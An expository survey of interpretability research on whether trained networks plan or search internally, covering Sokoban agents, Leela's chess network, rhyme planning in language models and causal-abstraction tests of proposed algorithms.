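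### Looking for the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained another DRC network and looked for plans in its activations. Their definition of planning is close to the strict one, and their procedure had three parts:

1. Probe for plans. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another probe predicted the agent's own steps. Each probe saw only the 32 activations for the square in question, and did far better than a probe that saw the board itself.
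2. Watch the plans form. The predictions for all the squares together looked like arrows tracing routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels an obvious route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the obvious one turned out to be blocked.
3. Alter the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the activations so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one.

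The probes alone could not have shown that the network plans. A probe could also use activations to predict the later pushes of a network that always pushed each box right until it hit a wall. The alterations are stronger evidence, because the network usually followed the route the researchers had chosen. When they altered the last layer, it took the long route in 98.8 per cent of the levels that tested its own path and 80.6 per cent of those that tested a box's path. After random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

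Bush and colleagues had only 25 original levels of each kind, which they rotated and reflected to make 200. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test, trying to change the direction of a box's next move in difficult standard levels. They succeeded 49 per cent of the time with a given direction, and 82.5 per cent if success with any of the three alternative directions counted. The attempt often failed when the new move would have left a box stuck. This may mean that the network checks where a push leads, although Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they edited only one square, and the activations for other squares still contained the old plan.

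The probes also help to explain the network's outward behaviour. When Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for five steps, the arrows increasingly matched its later moves. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point as the plans became readable. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step while the agent was circling, compared with 1.37 at similar moments when it wasn't. So the network seems to use the extra time to extend a plan, as Guez and colleagues had inferred but could not check.

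The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because Bush and colleagues relied on examples in which it seemed to abandon a bad route. Finding out whether it compares routes required working out how it builds them.

### How the network builds a route

In their later study of path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process through the network's weights. A channel is a grid of activations, one for each square of the board. The network's memory has 96 channels, and 59 of them represent future movements of the agent or the boxes. When they erased what these 59 had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

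The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible moves on squares beside the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these marks into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight ahead are larger than those for turning, so it prefers straight paths.
3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. The same weights carry these numbers back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over.
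4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active in the network at first, but one was slightly stronger and eliminated the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

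This result revises their 2024 conclusion, held with low confidence, that the network did not search. The path channels contain both the competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them.

The weights in the second step also form part of a world model, because they encode where a box will be after a push in each direction. The network learned this even though Guez and colleagues trained it with a model-free method.

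The activations in the path channels behave somewhat like values. Targets strengthen a path's activations, obstacles weaken them, and the network takes the path with the strongest activations. But they don't measure how much reward a path would bring. Every step is penalised in training, so a long path should have a lower value than a short one, yet its activations are no weaker. The network usually takes the short path because that path's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

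### Whether this is search

The process differs from Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in almost every detail:

| | MCTS | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Future positions, with statistics for each branch | Possible movements, marked on a map of the present board |
| Where it starts | The present position | The boxes and the targets |
| How it evaluates | Averages the estimates that come back through a branch | Strengthens paths near targets and weakens blocked ones |
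| How it chooses | Takes the most-visited move | Lets competing directions suppress each other |

It is also less thorough than a classical search, which keeps track of the positions it has examined and can continue until none are left. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and gave it long but simple zigzag levels. It solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on anything larger, however much time it had. When they later made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large, the network solved a level on a 40 by 40 board, so it may have failed earlier because long paths faded before they were complete. The researchers also found no correlation between the time the network needed for a level and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

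The network nevertheless meets a strict definition of planning. It represents possible routes, rejects some because they are blocked, and moves according to the route that remains. Whether it searches is more debatable. It compares routes piece by piece, and a route can win by connecting first rather than by having the best predicted outcome. If search requires a separate score for each complete plan, the network doesn't search. I would call it a limited form of search because the routes compete and obstacles affect which one wins, though the label matters little once we know how the process works.

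Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal by optimising internally. The label is reasonable if choosing between routes in this way counts as optimising. It doesn't imply that the network has a goal outside Sokoban.

### Replications and other agents

The evidence for plans in DRC networks comes from several networks and two laboratories. Bush's group and Taufeeque's group trained their networks separately, the first on a symbolic description of the board and the second on images. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

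Both groups also report evidence of internal plans in a ResNet, which exposes a weakness in the thinking-time test. A ResNet has no memory, so it produces the same output however many times it sees the same board, and extra time can't improve its play. An observer who relied on that test would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't plan.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a check on Bush and colleagues' findings. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents the original research question and a trained Sokoban network, but withheld the findings and blocked internet access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. They were better at finding plans with probes than at changing the network's behaviour, and they didn't discover that the network plans from both ends. The replication is only partial, and the language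 models behind the agents may have seen the original paper in their training data.

ForageWorld is a less clear-cut test of planning than Sokoban. In 2025 Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues used this simulated landscape, which has predators and scattered patches of food that run out, to study agents that can see only part of their surroundings. They analysed the agents' behaviour and internal activity together, as a neuroscientist might with an animal. Agents with no explicit world model or special memory module still behaved in a structured, planning-like way. But organised trips between patches don't establish planning by themselves, because an agent could make them by remembering where food was and heading for the patch it had left alone the longest. An intervention like those in Sokoban would test for planning more directly.

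### Future moves in Leela's network

Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to imitate its own tree search. It could do this by looking ahead, or by recognising good moves without looking ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead with chess puzzles. From a set of 900,000, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't, because these seemed likely to require look-ahead. The results therefore can't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

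In one puzzle, White has to sacrifice a knight on g6. A black pawn takes it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They then used activation patching, running the network on the original position but replacing the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one and the squares of the first move and the change itself, had an average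 effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues next looked at how this information reaches the first move. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between squares. One head often seemed to carry it from the square of the later move back to that of the first. This head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for each position, one for every ordered pair of squares. They set the weight for that pair to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 18. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

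They also found that the connections in 78 of the 360 heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. These heads may help the network compute what a piece could do from the square it will reach later.

Finally, they trained a probe to read the player's second move from the activations before the first move. It was right 92 per cent of the time.

Together, these tests are strong evidence of look-ahead, but they don't show that the network plays through the moves in order. It might have learned a mating pattern that connects a knight sacrifice on g6 with a rook on h4, as experienced players do. Recognising that pattern would also require information about h4. A chess search has to consider the opponent's reply, but Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect from the square of the reply. They suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles.

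### One line of play or several

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer sequences. (The numbering counts both players' moves, so White's second move is the third.) Changing the activations for the square of the fifth move also usually affected the network's choice. The seventh move seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe could predict its square only slightly better from this network than from a random one.

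Cruz also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines of play. When he changed the position on squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. This is the best evidence that it considers more than one future, but a simpler explanation is that the network could contain separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own first move. Weakening one detector would then lead the network to choose the other move, even if it never evaluated where the two lines led. To establish search, someone would have to show that the network represents the outcome of each line and that changing a represented outcome changes the choice.

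The results differ greatly between types of puzzle. One attention head has a large effect when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has much effect. Leela's network solved both types, so an observer who saw only the solutions would have no reason to suspect a difference. In the second type, the network may look ahead in some other way, or it may rely on patterns. A correct solution therefore does not establish that the network used the kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

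### Correct answers that disappear

False negatives are easier to demonstrate in Leela. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the network fails. They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the full network chose another. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

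They collected 8,648 of them, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the correct first move had been played for it. This makes it unlikely that the network fails because it can't play the continuation.

A correct move in a middle layer isn't enough to show look-ahead, however. The middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves, and most of the solutions are checks or captures, so these layers could find many of them by a simple preference. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles:

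- Changing activations on the square of the player's second move again had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move.
- Setting the same single attention weight to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

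They also looked at forgotten puzzles in which the tests had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. In 29.9 per cent of these, the correct move no longer ranked first after the single attention weight was removed. This is good evidence that look-ahead helped to produce a correct answer that the network then failed to give, but it doesn't establish that this happened in all 8,648 puzzles.

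The last layers must override the correct answer. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

To test this, they changed the activations to make the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. They derived the direction of the change from ordinary positions, not from the puzzles. When they applied it in the second-to-last layer, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had solved.

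The steering result supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the network had already worked out 71.7 per cent of the solutions. On the separate set, the same change also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. I calculate from the published percentages that about 280 of the 519 newly solved puzzles were forgotten ones and about 240 were ones no layer had solved. Since most of these puzzles reward aggressive play, pushing the network towards aggression can produce a new correct answer as well as recover one it had already found. The tests on the attention weight are better evidence of an earlier computation.

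Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the network was doing what its training rewarded. They ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles and found that it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to prefer the solution. They observed forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but tested the causes in only one.

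An observer who saw only the network's chosen moves would wrongly conclude that it hadn't looked ahead in these cases. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those require checkmate in two moves. Missing one looks like clear evidence that a player didn't look ahead. Output probabilities may not help much either. In one example, the network gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8 per cent, and removing the attention weight reduced this to 1.0 per cent. An observer who saw only the first figure couldn't tell that look-ahead had contributed most of it.

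The observer could learn more from the network's other output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The observer could find this by entering the two resulting positions, without examining the network's internals. It would show that the network can recognise the better position when given it. But the observer would have looked ahead for the network, by trying both moves and comparing the results, and would still not know whether the network had done anything similar when it chose.

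## Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces one token at a time, much as Leela's network produces one move at a time. The model gives every possible next token a probability, the program around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This loop doesn't require the model to choose later words in advance, but writing some texts seems to require it. For example, the second line of a couplet has to make sense and end with a word that rhymes with the first line, and a writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. A model that writes out its reasoning can put a plan in its text, but researchers have also looked for plans that a model never writes down.

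### Reading later words from the activations

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to predict several coming tokens from a language model's activations at a single token. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion parameters, and at some layers they could predict its later output with more than 48 per cent accuracy. The activations at one token therefore often carry information about words the model hasn't yet written.

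In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. They asked language models to write stories, used probes to predict features of each story from the model's activations on the prompt, and took accurate predictions as a sign of planning.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose the model has just written 4. If its activations contain the number 4 and the rule "add two", a probe can learn to predict 10. But the probe may be doing the adding. The model may not compute 10 until it has written 8, so 10 needn't influence any earlier number.

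Information that a model computes to predict the next word can also happen to help with later ones. For example, a model that works out that a sentence is about a trial in order to predict "judge" can use the same information later to predict "verdict". In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine called such information breadcrumbs. They contrasted it with pre-caching, in which a model computes something that doesn't help with the next word because it will help with a later one. To tell the two apart, they trained models so that the computation at one token was never adjusted to improve predictions at later tokens. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that normally trained models pre-cache. On ordinary text, the results pointed more towards breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size. A model that pre-caches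 need not have chosen a later word, since it might store only an intermediate result.

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a version of Dong's experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a probe to predict the animal, out of the four most common ones, from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer. Next they replaced all the activations at that token with those from another prompt, which had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually the animal didn't change.

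So the information that the probe reads at the last token mostly doesn't determine the animal. The model might still have chosen an animal earlier in the prompt, because the replacement didn't change the other tokens. But the sentences give little sign of preparation. One introduces "a small, curious fox", and many other animals could be small and curious.

### The rhyming study

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a suspected plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked what the model wrote. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

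Researchers searched Claude's activations for features, which are patterns that ideally each stand for one concept. A second network is trained to break the activations into features, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed these features at the line break and let Claude write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line about "a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. The middle of the line changed as well as the end, losing the comparison "like a starving", which leads naturally to "rabbit".

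This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because changing the represented word changed both the ending and the words that led to it. Suppressing "rabbit" is more informative than adding "green" because it shows that Claude was already writing towards a word of its own. Adding "green" shows only that Claude can write towards a word that someone has inserted.

The study doesn't show how often Claude plans ahead. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. In a separate sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made Claude end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same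 model because Claude's weights are secret.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen turned the logic of the rhyming study into a definition. A model has a latent plan, meaning one that it doesn't write down, if it contains a representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning. The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
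2. Backward planning. The representation also causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

They illustrate the second condition with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" anyway, so the early representation doesn't affect the words in between. Under their definition, a model that meets both conditions has look-ahead, whether or not it considered any other word.

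Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", where the choice of "an" depends on the noun that follows. We can't tell from the output alone whether the model chose "accountant" first and then the matching article, or wrote "an" first and then picked a job title that begins with a vowel.

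The task had 458 examples, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". The two smallest models always answered "a", which was right 77 per cent of the time. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" examples right, and the largest model got more than 80 per cent of them right.

The small models can fail even when they find the right answer. In another task, the prompt said that there were five dogs and that four of them went away, and the models had to continue "Now there". The smallest models gave the correct number but wrote "are 1 dog". The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters correctly wrote "is".

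In the article task, the researchers found features for the expected noun, such as "accountant", at the point where the model was about to write the article. They tested them in three ways:

- They switched the features off in examples that the model had got right. It became less likely to write "an".
- They made the features five times as strong in examples that the model had got wrong. It became much more likely to write "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.
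- They strengthened the features again, but froze all the others. The benefit largely disappeared.

The last test showed that strengthening the pattern for "accountant" promotes "an" mostly through other features, so the model seems to go from the noun to the article by an intermediate step. This counts against the rival explanation that the two patterns happen to be similar, in which case strengthening the first would promote "an" directly, without any planning.

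None of this had much effect on examples that called for "a". The models write "a" by default and seem to need the upcoming noun only to write "an". An observer therefore learns almost nothing about planning from a correct "a", even if the model does plan for "an".

The ability is also inconsistent. In Spanish, the noun's gender determines whether the article is "el" or "la", and the models wrote "la" correctly at most 60 per cent of the time. Changing the noun features had little effect because few were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with the common ones.

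### Rhyming with little preparation

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models write the second lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics. They generated the first lines with another language model so that the Qwen-3 models couldn't have memorised the couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model about 60 per cent of the time.

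Tracing the features suggested that these models produce rhymes differently from Claude. The rhyme has little effect on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending become active and cause the model to copy the sound it has to match, such as "-ayed", from the end of the first line. The model then uses that sound to choose the last word.

The researchers checked this by weakening the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This meets the first condition, although the features represent a sound to match and not yet a word to aim for.

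To test the second condition, they checked whether the words in the middle of the line set up the new rhyme. They took the original second line and the one written under the intervention, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both while they continued to push it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the new line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have used that rhyme more often when finishing the new line than when finishing the original. It used it about equally often for both. When they stopped pushing, the model finished the new line with the old rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so the earlier words had done little to commit it to the new rhyme.

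Hanna and Ameisen did find some shorter plans in the largest models. A feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, and larger models did so more often. But these features appeared in only a small minority of the couplets, and the results depended on how strongly the researchers activated them.

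### Other open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as a plan only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it changed the next word, changed something in between and removed the later word. No feature met these criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word, where cues about sound ("-et") and compulsion ("had to grab") combined. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

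The same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer code. In one task it had to sort pairs of values by the second value, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote a comma that made room for the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the "1" never appeared. The missing "1" adds little evidence of planning, because closing the bracket removes it whatever caused the change. But the feature that affected the comma also pointed to the "1", which is some evidence that the model planned. On other tasks, and even from one token to the next, the model switched between planning and improvising.

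In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's result on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. (Prolepsis is Jacopin's term for an early decision that no later layer corrects.) In one test, Gemma had to supply the last word of a four-line poem whose final line began "And found a hidden passage". The natural ending rhymed with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that sound and added one for "around" at each token of the prompt in turn. The probability of "around" jumped to 46 per cent when the change was made at the last token, but stayed near 5 in 100 million when it was made at any other.

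The sharp peak resembles the one that Anthropic found in Claude, but it is in a different place. Claude's plan was at the line break, with a whole line still to write. Gemma's peak is at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, so the intervention affects only the choice of the next word and can't show planning. Jacopin's first version presented the result as a replication of Claude's planning site. The revised version of July 2026 corrects this and reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these two models.

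Jacopin also found that rhyming words appear in Llama's middle layers and then disappear before the output. Sandmann and colleagues found a similar pattern for correct chess moves in Leela's network.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *What's the plan?*, reporting both forward and backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They intervened using average activations rather than features. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the activations over many lines ending in each sound, took the difference between the two averages, and added one and a half times that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the old one.

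Maar and colleagues' test of backward planning is unusual because part of it needs only black-box access. They took a second line that the model had written, deleted its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to finish what was left. Without the first line to rhyme with, the model should produce a rhyming word more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads to it. Every model produced rhyming words more often than chance. By itself this could be an effect of topic, since a first line about a bird's wing may lead to a second line about birds, which might well end in "sing". But when they kept the same first line and steered the model towards another rhyme, in most cases the completions matched the new rhyme about as often as they had matched the old one, which topic can't easily explain.

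Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen all tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models doesn't explain why their results disagree, but the differences between their tests probably do. Hanna and Ameisen were still pushing the model towards the new rhyme when they compared the two unfinished lines, which could have hidden a small benefit from the words already written. Maar and colleagues removed every influence except those words, so a small benefit would show. They also deleted only the last word, so a model could pass their test by preparing for the rhyme two or three words before the end. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward from the first line, and these usually matter only towards the end of the second line.

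Their evidence for forward planning needs similar care. Steering the last word of the first line worked in all the models, mostly in the early layers. But changing that word's activations may make the model treat the line as if it ended in a different sound. A model that looks back for the rhyme only when it needs the rhyming word would respond the same way. Steering at the line break, where Claude kept its candidate rhymes, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

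Preparation over a few words therefore seems common, while a plan that shapes a whole line has good support only in Claude. These are the accounts of how different models arrive at a rhyme:

| Model | Study | How it finds the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | Represents candidate words before the second line and writes towards one |
| Qwen-3 14B | Hanna and Ameisen | Looks back for the sound near the end of the line, with occasional short plans |
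| Gemma 2 9B | Maar and colleagues | Carries the sound forward through two attention heads, mostly near the end |
| Gemma 2 2B | Nainani and colleagues | Combines cues of sound and theme at the last word |

A reader could not sort the models into these rows from the couplets alone. Rhyming shows that a model can match sounds while making sense, and some models can do this without choosing the rhyme word in advance. Deleting last words, as Maar and colleagues did, might help the reader sort the models, but it would not show whether the preparation began at the line break or three words from the end.

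The open models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026. Maar's and Hanna's groups both found that planning increases with model size, so weak planning at 14 billion parameters is poor evidence of how much the largest models plan.

### Whether a model compares several endings

Search involves comparing several possible futures. The best candidate for it is what Claude did at a line break in a poem, where "rabbit" and "habit" were both active as possible rhymes. When the researchers suppressed one, the other took over.

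But two active words can compete without Claude evaluating the lines they would lead to. The sound of "grab it" supports both words, and the carrot gives extra support to "rabbit". If Claude writes towards whichever word has more support, it would end the line with "habit" when "rabbit" is suppressed, as the researchers observed. Anthropic's interventions changed the candidate words, not an assessment of how each line would turn out, such as a judgement that "habit" would fit the carrot badly. The alternative lines that Cruz found in Leela's network raise the same problem.

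Sampling the same prompt many times also doesn't show whether Claude compares possible endings, or plans ahead at all. If it ends the line with "rabbit" on some runs and "habit" on others, it might have weighed both words every time. It might instead have aimed at only one word on each run, or started the line with a different word by chance and chosen each later word to fit the ones before it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic's researchers in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that can look for unspoken words in larger models. The lens estimates how much a pattern of activations tends to raise the probability of each token, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to pick out patterns that generally make the model more likely to say a word, not just in the current context. At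 any given point in the text, the lens produces a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The model uses these representations for more than producing words. Once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, according to Anthropic's summary. When the researchers blocked all of these representations, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it could no longer do more complex reasoning. A larger model can therefore hold concepts that it doesn't write down and use them to work out an answer.

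A word can rank highly in a list of unspoken words without being an option that Claude was considering. "Halfway" describes how far the count had got, and other words can rank highly because they are associated with the topic or are intermediate results. Even a list with "rabbit" first and "habit" second would show only that Claude was more disposed to say "rabbit" than "habit". A model that had never compared the two lines could produce the same ranking.

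## What access to internals would settle the question

Researchers can read and change the activations of the open models that write rhymes, but they still disagree about how far ahead those models plan. The parts of a trained network aren't labelled, so researchers have to work out what each part does, and several answers may fit the same evidence. AlphaZero is known to search because programmers wrote its search and named the parts, such as "visit count".

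### Search written as ordinary code

When the search is a program wrapped around a network, the source code shows how the program builds its tree and what it does with the results. It doesn't show what happened on a particular occasion. A chess program may play its opening moves from a stored book, and a product may search only when a customer pays for a slower mode. An execution log can fill this gap. For one move chosen by MCTS, it should record:

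1. The set-up: the versions of the program and the network, the settings, and any random numbers used.
2. The tree: every node, the move that leads to it and the simulated state it represents.
3. The simulations: the path that each one followed and the value it returned.
4. The statistics: the prior, visit count and mean value of every branch.
5. The choice: the calculation that turned the final statistics into a move.

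An auditor can use such a log to check whether the visit counts explain the move. In the earlier example with 97 simulations, move A had 14 visits, B had 79 and C had 4. A program that plays the most-visited move should have played B. If it played A, something other than the visit counts determined the move.

The record of the choice matters most, because a program could log a full search accurately and then choose its move without using the result. To rule this out, the auditor can restore the program to the end of the search, swap the counts of A and B, and check that it now plays A instead of B. This test intervenes on the program's internals, but it is easy to interpret because the code shows which numbers are the counts.

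Source code can also reveal a search that an observer wouldn't expect. Ruoss and colleagues' "searchless" chess player let Stockfish choose between clearly winning moves, which is obvious from the code but hard to detect from the games.

For a product built on a language model, the log would list every call to the model, its input and output, and any scores used to choose which text to continue. Such a log would have settled the argument about o3. A program that makes a thousand calls with the same prompt and then takes a vote is running separate chains, while one whose later calls continue the best results of earlier ones is searching a tree. The log would not show what the model computes during a single call.

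### A complete recording without labels

Someone with a network's weights can record every activation during a run. The record includes every step of the computation, but its numbers have no labels. On a 10 by 10 board, the memory of the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied holds 96 numbers for each square, or 9,600 at a time. Some of these numbers represent a route for a box, but nothing in the record indicates this.

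A recording also shows only what happened. Programs P and D, which decided whether to capture a knight, would leave the same record of predictions and moves, although only P uses its predictions. So for learned search, investigators most need to be able to run the network repeatedly with chosen changes, not just have a copy of its activations.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A test works like this:

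1. Write down the algorithm, including the values it computes on the way to its output.
2. Match each of these values to a part of the network. This matching is called an alignment.
3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. During the base run, replace the part matched to one value with what it contained in the source run.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and work out what it would now output.
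5. Check whether the network gives that output, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

The replacement is called an interchange intervention. The share of replacements after which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose a network chooses between moves A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The proposed tree search values each move by the reply that is worst for the network, then picks the move with the higher value. Suppose also that researchers have matched the value of A to one group of activations and the value of B to another.

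| Run | Replies to A | Value of A | Replies to B | Value of B | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 2 | 2 | A |
| Source | 5 and 1 | 1 | 3 and 0 | 0 | A |
| Base, with the source's value of A | 6 and 3 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 2 | B |
| Base, with both of the source's values | 6 and 3 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 0 | A |

The network chooses A in both ordinary runs. If it carries out the algorithm, it should switch to B when it receives only the source's value of A, and return to A when it receives both values. A network that represents these values but doesn't use them to choose would choose A every time. The network would also choose A every time if the researchers had mistaken its final decision for the value of A, because they would only be replacing one decision to play A with another.

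The researchers can also test how the network combines the replies. Like the proposed algorithm, a rival algorithm that averaged the two replies would choose A in both ordinary runs. If the researchers replace only the 3 in the base run with the 1 from the source, the worse reply to A is worth 1, so the proposed algorithm switches to B. The rival still chooses A, because the average for A is 3.5 and the average for B is 3.

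Cruz's evidence that Leela's network considers alternative lines of play lacks this kind of test.

The accuracy score needs a baseline. If the algorithm predicts a different move after only one replacement in five, a network whose move never changed would still score 80 per cent. Few networks score 100 per cent, so *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the score as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

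Networks often spread a value over many activations, which makes the matching harder. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns which combinations of activations to replace. It rotates the activations so that each new axis can combine many of them, then looks for the values along these axes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended this method to Alpaca, a language model.

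### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

A good match shows that the proposed algorithm is one explanation of the network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an explanation would be the only one, using networks small enough to check a very large number of explanations by computer.

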